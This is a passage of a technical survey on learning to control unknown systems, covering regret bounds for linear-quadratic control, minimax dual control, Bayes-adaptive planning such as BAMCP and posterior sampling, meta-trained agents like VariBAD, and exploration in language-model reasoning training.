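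The theorem assumes that the system is stable on its own or that the engineer already has a controller that stabilises it. It also assumes that holding the output steady does not require ever larger actions, and that the parameters lie in a known bounded set. Lai and Wei added short episodes of random probing, so their controller is not purely certainty-equivalent. Singh and colleagues use a similar schedule, with later episodes near periods 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million.

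Lai and Wei's result covers only the limit of large T. Singh and colleagues proved bounds for every T, of order log T if the noise is bounded and log³ T for a wider class that includes normally distributed noise. Dividing by a poor early estimate can produce very large actions, so their controller limits the size of its actions.

### What good control hides

For most controllers, the cost also depends on the actions. In the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, the state follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w and the cost is quadratic in the state x and the action u. The controller observes the state exactly, but A and B are unknown.

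In a one-dimensional version of an example from *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026), the state follows x′ = ax + bu + w, with a = 0.6, b = 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the cost per period is 0.82x² + u². The best control law is u = −0.3x, which has an average cost of exactly 1 per period. Under this law the state follows x′ = 0.3x + w, so the data can determine only that a − 0.3b = 0.3.

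A system with a = 0.45 and b = 0.5 would produce exactly the same data under u = −0.3x, so a controller that keeps using that law can never distinguish the two systems. The best law for this second system is about u = −0.18x, and using −0.3x instead raises its average cost by 2.1 percent.

With no cost on actions, being unable to determine a and b separately does no harm, because the best control law depends only on the ratio a/b, which can be estimated from the data. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, use this contrast to explain why the self-tuning regulator is an easier problem.

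Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, traced the difficulty to the absence of dual control in certainty equivalence. They revisited a remedy that biases the estimate towards parameters with a low optimal cost. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011), in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, used a related idea, optimism, to derive the first regret bound for LQR. Their controller keeps a set of systems consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable one were true. It performs well if that system is the true one; otherwise, the results eventually contradict the assumption and the set shrinks.

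Under suitable assumptions about stability and the starting point, their regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. But each update requires solving an optimisation problem that has no known efficient algorithm, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Posterior sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior, also achieves regret of this order in one-dimensional systems, according to *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control* (2018).

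### Why the regret grows like √T

A much simpler method achieves the same rate. It estimates A and B, applies the control law that would be best if the estimates were exact, and adds a little random noise to every action. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, derived the method's regret from how little a small estimation error worsens performance.

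In Liu's example, if the controller uses a law that is too strong, with a coefficient off by 0.2, the average cost rises by 8.1 percent. An error of 0.1 raises it by 2.1 percent, and an error of 0.01 by only 0.02 percent. The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so an error ten times smaller adds about a hundred times less cost.

Mania and colleagues proved this for LQR in general. If the estimates of A and B are within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent law's cost per period exceeds the best law's by at most Cε². Both C and the limit on ε depend on the system. The main version of their theorem assumes positive costs on every state variable and action, and a system that the actions can steer from any state to any other.

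Added noise with variance η costs about η per period, or exactly 2η in the example. Each noisy action also provides about η units of information about the combination of parameters that good control hides. After t periods, the squared error ε² is therefore about 1/(tη). Over T periods, ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise costs Tη and the remaining error costs T × 1/(Tη), so the regret is

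Tη + 1/η.

This regret is lowest at η = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. With 10,000 periods, η = 0.01 gives a regret of 100 + 100 = 200, while an η ten times larger or smaller gives 1,010. If T is not known in advance, the controller can reduce the noise variance as 1/√t, the same rate at which the squared size of the advertising firm's experiments fell.

This result depends on the flat minimum. If an error of ε added about ε to the loss in each period instead of ε², the regret would be Tη + √(T/η), and the best choice of η would give a total of order T^(2/3). Over a million periods that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Dean and colleagues obtained the higher rate in 2018 because the guarantee for their more robust controller was proportional to ε. The same can happen with certainty equivalence if the best action lies at the edge of a region where the loss jumps.

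The title of the paper by Mania and colleagues credits certainty equivalence, but the policy with √T regret also probes on purpose by adding noise. Without the noise, nothing in this argument ensures that the controller learns the hidden combination. They showed that the probing can be crude, since its strength depends only on time and the controller does not work out which information would be useful.

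### Why no policy has a better rate

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no exploration strategy can reduce the regret to a power of log T when A and B are both unknown. Some researchers had hoped that cleverer exploration would achieve this, since the cost is so flat near the optimum.

The reason is that two systems can behave the same under good control but need different control laws. If they differ by δ, using the wrong law loses about δ² per period, or Tδ² over T periods. To distinguish them, the controller has to deviate from the usual law until the squares of its deviations add up to about 1/δ², which adds about 1/δ² to the loss. When δ² = 1/√T, both losses are about √T. A controller that deviates less cannot distinguish the systems, so it loses about √T on at least one of them.

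Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound applies to every policy. Near almost any system, provided T is large enough, there is another on which the policy's regret is at least of order

√(m²nT),

where m is the number of inputs and n the number of state variables. They also proved that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate, apart from logarithms, on every system that a linear law can stabilise. The controller must start with a law that already does so.

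The lower bound also limits Bayesian planners. Liu proves a similar bound by averaging the regret over a prior concentrated on systems within a distance of order T^(−1/4) from each other. Even the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior has an average regret of order √T. One can divide a broader smooth prior into many such neighbourhoods, which suggests that the same rate holds for the broader prior. When something important about the system cannot be learned under good control, a planner with unlimited computing power can therefore achieve a smaller constant factor and lower early regret than simply adding noise, but it cannot reduce the power of T.

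### Exceptions with logarithmic regret

Prior knowledge can remove the hidden combination. If b is known in Liu's example, a − 0.3b = 0.3 gives a, and the system's noise provides enough data. Cassel, Cohen and Koren proved in 2020 that regret can be of order log² T when B is known. They proved the same for a known A, provided the best law makes full use of every input, so that the data reveal all of B.

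Liu's paper, from September 2026, gives a general condition called controller identifiability. It holds if every small change in the system that is invisible under the best law also leaves that law unchanged. Suppose Liu's system has a second state variable that follows

x₂′ = s(0.3x + u) + w₂,

with s unknown. The best action is still −0.3x, which makes the bracket zero. The controller never learns s, but it never needs to.

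Liu considers systems within a constant times T^(−1/4) of a known model, with a positive cost on every action. For suitably regular noise, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order log T if the condition holds and √T if it fails. If the best control law does not change to first order, the regret stays bounded. But the condition is demanding, because whenever A is invertible, it requires the data from good control to identify every unknown parameter.

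In November 2026, Vignola and colleagues extended the condition to problems where some or all actions are free, which makes it easier to meet. They proved that certainty equivalence then has expected regret of at most order log² T, with noise added only during a warm-up whose length grows like log T. The controller needs an initial stabilising law and rough bounds on the parameters.

They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with no penalty on the force. One learning algorithm was given the pole's length, which determines how the force divides between moving the cart and tilting the pole, but not the force's strength. The other had to estimate the force's effects on the cart and the pole separately. Over 700,000 steps, the first algorithm's regret was consistent with the theorem, and the second's grew visibly faster.

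Free actions are not always enough. Vignola and colleagues also considered the system

x₁′ = x₂/4 + θu + w₁,

x₂′ = u + w₂,

where θ is between −0.05 and 0.05. If θ = 0, the best action is always zero and the data contain no information about θ. For any other value the condition holds, but the constant in the log² T bound grows without limit as θ approaches zero. The worst-case regret over the whole family is therefore at least of order √T, even when actions are free.

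### What the rate leaves out

The rates differ less in practice than their names suggest.

| Periods T | log T | log² T | log³ T | √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 85 | 781 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 191 | 2,637 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 18 | 339 | 6,250 | 10,000 |

A bound of log³ T stays above √T until T reaches about 25 million periods. Constants can matter even more. For the family with unknown θ and free actions, Vignola and colleagues' lower bound is 0.00036√T − 2.4, which is negative for the first 44 million periods.

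The upper bounds can be just as uninformative. For the system x′ = x + bu + w with a cost of x² + u², the cost-to-go when the system is known is hx² plus a constant, where h = ½ + √(¼ + 1/b²). Simchowitz and Foster's guarantee for certainty equivalence requires estimation errors below 1/(54h⁵). With b = 1, h is 1.62 and the limit is 0.0017, which would take roughly 360,000 observations to reach with unit noise and input. But if the estimates of both coefficients are off by 0.1, about 60 times the limit, the average cost rises by no more than about 2.7 percent.

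A weaker actuator makes the system much harder to learn. With b = 0.1, h rises to 10.5, and reaching the required accuracy would take about 50 trillion observations. The upper and lower bounds on regret depend on T in the same way, but the upper bound contains a factor of h^5.5 and the lower bound a factor of h^(−2). At h = 10.5, the first factor is nearly 50 million times the second. Mania and colleagues show that no constant can cover all systems. If b is tiny but its estimate is exactly zero, no control law can stabilise the estimated system.

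An estimate with the wrong sign is worse. Suppose b is −0.1 and the controller estimates 0.1. The resulting law, u = −0.95x, makes the state grow by 9.5 percent per period, or about 9,000-fold in 100 periods, unless the controller corrects the estimate. The theorems rule this out by assuming a stabilising law or a sufficiently accurate first estimate. In practice, finding either may be the hardest part of the problem.

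Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, avoid relying on certainty equivalence while uncertainty is large. Their controller minimizes the cost for the most likely system, but only among control laws that stabilize every plausible system. It also directs its exploration at the parameters whose uncertainty rules out the certainty-equivalent law. Mania and colleagues also recommend robust design when uncertainty is moderate, because certainty equivalence becomes better only once the errors are small.

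*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) removes the need for an initial stabilising law by adjusting the control law directly, without first estimating the system. The designer must instead supply a stable model whose behaviour the real system can match. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) notes that learning the system is the main source of regret, and that a controller that learns from only one system still needs extensive data.

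The theorems also assume that the true system is in the class under study. According to Liu, a small error in the assumed structure can add a term proportional to T times the square of that error. Leaving out constants, a structural error of 0.1 would make this term 100 over 10,000 periods, which equals √T, and 10,000 over a million periods, which is ten times √T. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* gives a different reason to probe when the model is incomplete. The amount of unmodelled behaviour his adaptive controller can provably tolerate is proportional to how strongly the inputs excite the system.

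Regret is hard to detect in a single run. In Liu's example, the total cost over 10,000 periods has a standard deviation of about 155 from chance alone, even under the best control law, so a logarithmic regret of around ten would show up only in an average over many runs.

### Adding a prior back

Regret theorems compare a policy with a controller that knows the system, so they do not directly show how far the policy falls short of the Bayes-optimal one. Liu's bounds show where such a gap can arise. If the true system is within a distance r of a known model, using the best control law for that model gives a regret of at most order Tr², plus a constant. Probing can improve the rate only if Tr² is larger than √T, so r must be larger than about T^(−1/4).

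In Liu's example, the systems that look alike can be written as a = 0.6 + 0.3s and b = 1 + s. If s has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and there are 10,000 periods, using u = −0.3x throughout has an expected regret of about 5. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1/√t would add about 40 to the regret, before counting any remaining error. A planner who knew the prior and the horizon would see that this noise adds more regret than it could remove.

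With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a million periods, never probing is now the worse choice, losing about 8,000. The same noise schedule loses about 400 from the noise and, once the estimates are reasonably accurate, at most about 500 from the remaining error. The Bayes-optimal policy adjusts its probing to the prior and the time left, so it would do at least as well in both cases.

### Planning for the worst case

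The minimax approach replaces the prior with an imagined opponent who chooses the system and the disturbances. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, November 2025) gave an exact solution for one class of systems when the goal is to keep the state small relative to the disturbances.

In one dimension, the system is x′ = ax + bu + w, where a is either α or −α, b is either 1 or −1, and actions are free. The controller knows α but neither sign. If it knew both, it could cancel ax exactly and leave only the disturbance. The sum of the squared states would then be at most the sum of the squared disturbances, plus a term for the initial state. Without the signs, the best guarantee multiplies the disturbances by

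(α + √(1 + α²))²,

which is 5.8 for α = 1 and 17.9 for α = 2. Rantzer's lower bound confirms a conjecture that Vinnicombe made in 2004 for the one-dimensional case.

The optimal policy compares the evidence for the best-fitting parameters, computed from past data, with a threshold of 2α²x². If the evidence reaches the threshold, the controller takes the certainty-equivalent action. Otherwise it randomises. In one dimension, it can do this by always acting at full strength, with size αx, and choosing the direction at random.

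| Evidence, as a share of the threshold | Probability of the certainty-equivalent action | Probability of the opposite action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 0% |

With no evidence, Rantzer's controller acts at full strength in a random direction, whereas a cautious controller with a symmetric prior would do nothing. The expected square of the next state, before the disturbance is added, is 2α²x² whichever signs the opponent has chosen. The result also provides evidence about the signs. If the controller always pushed in the same direction, the opponent could choose the signs that make that direction wrong.

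The threshold grows with the square of the state x. With α = 1, the threshold is 2 at x = 1, so evidence of 2 is enough for certainty equivalence. At x = 2 the threshold is 8, and with the same evidence the controller takes the certainty-equivalent action with a probability of only 62.5 percent. A controller that had stopped exploring can therefore start exploring again after a large disturbance, when acting on the wrong signs would do more harm.

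Rantzer's solution covers systems with many dimensions, but the controller must see the whole state, actions must be free, and B must be known except for its sign. The matrix A must be α times an orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect the state but must scale every direction equally. Rantzer also notes that two inequalities in the proof need further elaboration.

In two simulations, with 10 and 100 dimensions, the controller had to make one system follow another without knowing the matrix A. It succeeded after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps respectively, when it had enough data to estimate A in every direction. After that, its estimate of A improved more slowly because the small remaining difference between the two systems provided less information.

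## Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, 1996 to 2026

A few matrices describe a linear system completely, but reinforcement learning researchers usually start from a more general model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. If the decision-maker, called the agent, knows these probabilities, dynamic programming gives the best policy.

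### Counts as part of the state

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can add its belief about them to the state, as Bellman and Kalaba proposed in 1959. The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. J. J. Martin developed the idea for Markov chains in a 1967 book, and Michael Duff's 2002 thesis, *Optimal learning*, studied how to compute the solution. The rewards can be unknown too, for example when they depend on what a person wants.

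Suppose a courier has to make several deliveries from one depot, and her return trips after deliveries don't count. Each delivery by road takes 5 minutes. The drawbridge route takes 2 minutes if the bridge is down, but if it is up, she is back at the depot after 2 minutes without having made the delivery. Each attempt to cross the bridge succeeds with the same unknown probability θ. Her prior is equivalent to having seen one success and two failures, so she gives the next attempt a 1/3 chance of success.

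Her state consists of her location, the number of deliveries left and the two counts. Each attempt adds one to one of the counts, which is all Bayes' rule requires here. If there are more than two possible next states, the agent keeps a count for each, and this kind of belief is called a Dirichlet distribution.

If θ were exactly 1/3, she would need 6 minutes per delivery by the bridge, so the certainty-equivalent policy always takes the road. The Bellman equation gives these expected times in minutes.

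| Deliveries left | Road throughout | Best plan that starts with the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 10.17 |
| 3 | 15.00 | 14.92 |

With three deliveries left, she should try the bridge. If it is up, she is back at the start with three deliveries still to make, but her counts are now one and three, so the road is best.

Her certainty also depends on the counts. Alpcan and Shames, in *An Information-Based Learning Approach to Dual Control*, use a variance formula for such counts that gives her estimate of 1/3 a standard deviation of 0.24. Counts of 10 and 20 would give the same estimate with a standard deviation of only 0.08. The bridge is worth using only if θ is above 0.4, and with these larger counts even two successes would raise her estimate only to 0.375. Nothing she could learn would then change her route for the last delivery, so she should take the road every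 time.

A problem with ten states and four actions needs 400 transition counts. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of hyper-states, which combine the state with these counts, grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

### Bonuses and polynomials

One way to avoid this growth is to plan with the estimated model and add a bonus for informative actions, as some dual controllers do. Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derived such bonuses from a certainty-equivalence approximation to dual control. Their method combines a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty with a rule that turns this uncertainty into exploration. They tested it on mazes with movable barriers, where an agent has reason to recheck passages it found blocked.

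In *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2006), Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues instead looked for structure in the exact solution. They found that the expected time of any fixed plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. On the courier's last delivery, for example, her expected time is 7 − 5θ if she tries the bridge once before taking the road, and 9 − 12θ + 5θ² if she is willing to try it twice. To find the best plan, she averages each polynomial over her belief and chooses the lowest average, which here is 5, the constant time for taking the road straight away.

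The polynomials become longer as the horizon grows, so Poupart and colleagues' algorithm, BEETLE, approximates them with a fixed set of simpler functions. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), BEETLE samples hyper-states from random interactions and applies the Bellman equation only at those. It does this before the agent starts acting, so it has to plan for many beliefs that may never arise.

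### Searching from the current belief

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, planned only from the belief that the agent actually holds. Their algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning or BAMCP, builds a tree of possible futures before each real action:

1. It draws one complete model from the current posterior.
2. Starting from the present state, it simulates a sequence of actions in that model. At each point in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N/n), where Q is the action's average return so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to that point, and c is a constant.
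3. When it reaches a future that is not yet in the tree, it adds it and completes the simulation with a simple, partly random policy.
4. It uses the resulting discounted reward to update the averages for all the actions along the path.
5. It repeats these steps with newly drawn models until time runs out, then takes the action with the highest average.

The algorithm never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, and the earlier bandit example shows why it doesn't need to. In that example, an untried option has a success rate of 0.7 or 0.2 with equal probability. Of 1,000 simulations that start with this option, about 500 use each rate, producing about 350 successes at the higher rate and 100 at the lower. So among the 450 simulations that continue after a success, 78 percent use the higher rate, which is the posterior probability. For this to hold, the action must depend only on the simulated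 history and not on the drawn model. Otherwise, the agent would plan as if it already knew the option's success rate.

Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, and checked this on bandit problems that the Gittins index solves exactly. Convergence was slow when two actions were almost equally good. One such problem, with a discount factor of 0.95, offered a sure payoff of 0.5 or an uncertain option with an expected payoff of 0.47. The uncertain option was slightly better, with a total discounted reward of 10.088 compared with 10.084.

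They then compared total rewards on four standard tasks. The double loop has nine states. The two grids have 25 and 100 cells, each with a single reward opposite the start. The maze has 264 states and three flags to collect. BAMCP had at most 0.25 seconds per step in the double loop, 1 second in the grids and 1.5 seconds in the maze.

| Method | Double loop | Small grid | Large grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
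| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3, another tree search | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS, which combines several sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BEB, the average model plus a bonus | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

BAMCP and the bonus method scored almost the same in the double loop, but BAMCP scored five times as high in the maze. The bonus method's scores may overstate how well it works, because Guez and colleagues had to tune its bonus for each task, while BAMCP used the same constant throughout. An older method based on the value of perfect information scored 818 in the maze, the closest to BAMCP of any method in the table.

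BAMCP also draws only the parts of a model that a simulation needs, which made it 35 times faster in the maze. This matters most when the model is too large to draw in full, as in the infinite grid where Guez and colleagues also tested it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) reports that the method came close to the best results known at the time in a range of environments. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the approach to agents that learn from data collected in advance.

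### Acting on one sampled model

Posterior sampling requires much less computation. The agent draws one model from its posterior, follows the policy that would be best if that model were true, and draws again after a set period, such as one episode of the task. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, so it is also called Thompson sampling.

Like certainty equivalence, posterior sampling treats a single model as right, so the agent only has to solve an ordinary Markov decision process. But the model changes from draw to draw, which makes the agent explore. In the bandit example, the new option's expected payoff is 0.05 below the familiar one's, so the certainty-equivalent agent never tries it. Posterior sampling draws the higher success rate half the time and then tries the option. After two failures, it still tries the option 12 percent of the time. Wrong draws become rare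 as evidence accumulates.

Posterior sampling explores without accounting for whether the information will be useful. With one round left, it still tries the new option half the time and loses 0.025 on average, although it can no longer use what it learns.

Posterior sampling can also overlook the best way to learn. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors. Opening a door takes a minute, and so does reading a notice that names the right door. Posterior sampling plans as if its sampled model were true, and each sampled model already specifies where the prize is, so the plan never includes reading the notice. The agent opens doors until it finds the prize, which takes 5.5 minutes on average. The Bayes-optimal agent reads the notice and finishes in 2 minutes.

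Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (*VariBAD*, 2019) measured a milder version of this waste in a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. Each episode lasted 15 steps, after which the agent returned to the start. The Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, did as well as an agent that knew the goal. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because it repeatedly picked one possible goal and took the shortest route there, crossing cells it had already checked.

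The loss can be small. In the double loop, a version of posterior sampling scored 377, less than 3 percent below BAMCP. Klenske and Hennig note that posterior sampling and bonuses can work well when a task restarts repeatedly, but that a controller in a single continuous trial may not return to a familiar state after a bad experiment.

### Why training across tasks produces Bayesian behaviour

A neural network can learn to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy without planning when it acts. In this form of meta-learning, the trainer repeatedly draws a task from a distribution, lets the network act in it for a fixed time, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The network needs a memory and is not told which task it faces.

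The policy's actions can depend only on what it has seen so far, and it is trained to maximize the average total reward over tasks. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the same quantity when the prior is the distribution of tasks, so if training finds the best possible policy, that policy is Bayes-optimal.

Predicting coin tosses is a simple case. For each episode, the trainer draws a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual result. Among episodes that start with three heads and a tail, the next toss is heads two thirds of the time. A network that predicts 2/3 has an average loss of 0.637, compared with 0.654 for one that predicts the observed frequency, 3/4. Training therefore favours 2/3, the Bayesian answer, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

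Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this argument on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems with known optimal solutions. They trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps and compared them with the optimal agents over 500 episodes. They measured the distance between the networks' probabilities and the optimal ones in the prediction tasks, and compared rewards in the bandit problems, where several policies can be optimal. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents, and in some examples they also worked on episodes of 30 steps.

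Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks keep track of the same information as the optimal agent. They fitted one mapping from the network's memory to the optimal agent's counts and another in the opposite direction. The optimal agent could reproduce the network's outputs well, but the reverse did not always hold. A likely reason is that the network stores unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same counts but may leave the network in different states. In the bandit problems, even the memories of untrained networks matched the optimal agent's counts fairly closely, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the networks' behaviour.

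The theory assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption may fail in more complex problems. Networks given only a few recent steps as input performed much worse. Giving them the whole episode restored almost all of the performance in some tasks but not in others.

### VariBAD

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, VariBAD, adds an explicit belief to such a network. An encoder reads the history and produces an approximate posterior over a short list of numbers that describes the task. During training, a decoder uses these numbers to predict past and future states and rewards, which trains the encoder to infer how the task will behave in states the agent has not yet visited. The policy receives the current state and the posterior.

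In the hidden-goal grid, VariBAD performed as well as an agent that already knew the goal, starting in the third episode. The exact Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested VariBAD on simulated robots that had to discover which direction or how fast to run, or cope with altered physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL², a simpler network with memory, adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which behaves much like posterior sampling, began to perform well in the third episode.

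*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of such adaptation. A racing car on an unfamiliar track should first accelerate and brake a few times to test how slippery the surface is, although this slows the first run.

### Limited training data

These methods assume that the trainer can draw as many tasks as needed. An agent trained on only a few tasks can perform them perfectly and still be uncertain about every new one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such an agent faces a Bayes-adaptive problem, even if it observes the full state.

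In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95 percent of the time, or read a map. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5 percent of new maps, looking through the windows is better. Here, ordinary training is a form of certainty equivalence, because it treats a policy that fits the training zoos as if it were right for all zoos.

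Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong guess and had to keep guessing until it was right. They trained it on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. Standard training produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely. An agent that ruled out each wrong guess did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

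Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that eliminates wrong labels guesses "shirt" first and makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory should guess at random. If it guessed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it would average 1 wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent should guess "shirt" two thirds of the time, which reduces the average to 0.8.

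They also show that a policy can be optimal in almost every plausible model and still be a bad choice. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the true model is one where an action gains 1 point per step, and a 1 percent chance that it is one where the action loses 200 per step. Suppose also that the agent has no memory, so it can't stop after a loss. Always taking the action loses 1.01 points per step on average, while doing nothing loses none.

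Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each policy for disagreeing with a combination of all four. Ghosh and colleagues call the four policies a crude approximation to a posterior. They tested LEEP on four video games with 200 training levels each. It clearly outperformed a standard algorithm, PPO, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. Training on only 50 levels of a maze game made PPO worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, but LEEP avoided this.

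### Exploration by language models

A language model can also act as an adaptive agent if its prompt contains the results of its earlier choices. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a set of models, now several generations old, on bandit problems in this way. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received summary statistics for each option instead of the raw history. Those statistics supplied the belief state, which the model would otherwise have had to work out.

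Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, applied Bayes-adaptive training to mathematical reasoning to study when a model should go back and try another approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't specifically encourage this, because a model can earn the full reward by memorising the answers to its training problems. When the researchers limited responses to 32 tokens (short pieces of text), a model learned to give the answer without reasoning. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems.

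A search among four equally likely answers illustrates the benefit of adapting. A fixed policy that cannot react to failure finds the right answer with probability 1/4, while an adaptive policy eliminates wrong answers until it succeeds. With 1,024 possible answers, the fixed policy's probability of success is about 0.001 and the adaptive policy's is still 1. This comparison assumes that the agent receives feedback on whether each attempt was right and that extra attempts carry no penalty. A model solving a new mathematics problem has no such feedback, so it has to estimate its own progress.

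The training method BARL samples five attempts at each problem and treats each resulting answer as a hypothesis about the correct one. It adds the true answer, which is available during training, as another hypothesis. At every step, it weights each hypothesis by the probability the model assigns to that answer, and lowers the weight if the rewards so far contradict the hypothesis. The model then learns to choose steps with a high weighted average value across the hypotheses.

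In a small test, a network had to write a given symbol three times in a row within 29 steps. It trained on 0 and 1 and was then tested on 2. Ordinary training taught it only the two sequences it had practised. BARL taught it to try a new sequence when one had failed, so it could also solve the task for 2.

The gains in mathematics were smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained each of three models three times and tested them on four sets of problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GRPO is a standard method that rewards correct answers, and the progress method also rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely.

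| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL has the highest average score for each model, but leads the next best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. For the Llama model, the lead is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. The difference in efficiency is greater, at least in tests on the smallest model, where BARL solved problems with up to 39 percent fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50 percent fewer than GRPO.

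Models that reconsidered more often were not more accurate. The smallest model reconsidered more often before training than after, when it was much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of this reconsidering was a stylistic habit that gathered little useful information.

### What a wrong prior costs

All these methods depend on a prior, whether someone writes it down or it comes from the training tasks. A prior that is too narrow usually does more harm than one that is too wide. Suppose an agent estimates a constant from ten readings with a noise variance of 1, and the constant itself varies from case to case with a variance of 1. With the correct prior, the average squared error is 0.09. If the agent assumes a variance of 100, the error is 0.10, the same as for the plain average of the readings, which uses no prior. If it assumes 0.01, the error is 0.83, about eight times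 that of the plain average.

More data would gradually correct this mistake, but a wrong prior can also prevent the agent from collecting the data. This can happen in the earlier example of the untried option, with a discount factor of 0.9 and success rates of 0.7 and 0.2 that really are equally likely. The familiar option yields a discounted total of 5, and the best policy adds about 0.47. An agent tries the new option only if it gives the higher rate a probability of more than about a quarter. An agent that starts at 20 percent never tries it, so it forgoes the entire 0.47 and never sees evidence against its prior. One that starts at 80 percent persists too long with a bad option, typically until failures outnumber successes by three instead of two. It loses only about 0.1, because its optimism leads it to collect the data that correct its prior.

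Guez and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior on their infinite grid, where the chance of a reward in a cell is its column's number times its row's number. The column numbers average 1/3 and the row numbers 2/3. They gave one version of BAMCP a prior with these two distributions swapped. Both priors put rewards in 2/9 of cells on average, so the wrong one was wrong only about where rewards were likely to be. A column whose number is 0.9 has rewards in 60 percent of its cells on average, while a row with the same number has them in only 30 percent. The agent with the correct prior collected more reward over 200 steps on 50 different grids.

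Trained agents are harder to correct because their prior is spread through the network's weights. If VariBAD is given a task from outside its training distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder to make incorrect inferences from the data and the policy to respond poorly to the unfamiliar posterior. The agent may then need further training.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent also acts in new situations as if it knew the uncertainty exactly. For a single bet, it treats an unknown coin with even prior odds the same as a coin it has seen land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. People often avoid the unknown coin, which can be useful if the prior may be wrong. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents respond to the difference between known and unknown odds, and reports that they worked in basic decision-making experiments.

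## When the unknown parameter is what a person wants, 2016 to 2026

A kitchen robot may know exactly how to bake an apple, blueberry or cherry pie without knowing which one its owner wants. The dynamics are known, and the unknown parameter θ determines the reward. The robot's evidence about θ is what its owner says and does.

Researchers have two main approaches to designing a system that doesn't know a person's objective. In reward learning, the system infers the objective and then optimises it. In an assistance game, the system plans under a distribution over possible objectives while it can still learn more from the person.

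### When the average objective is enough

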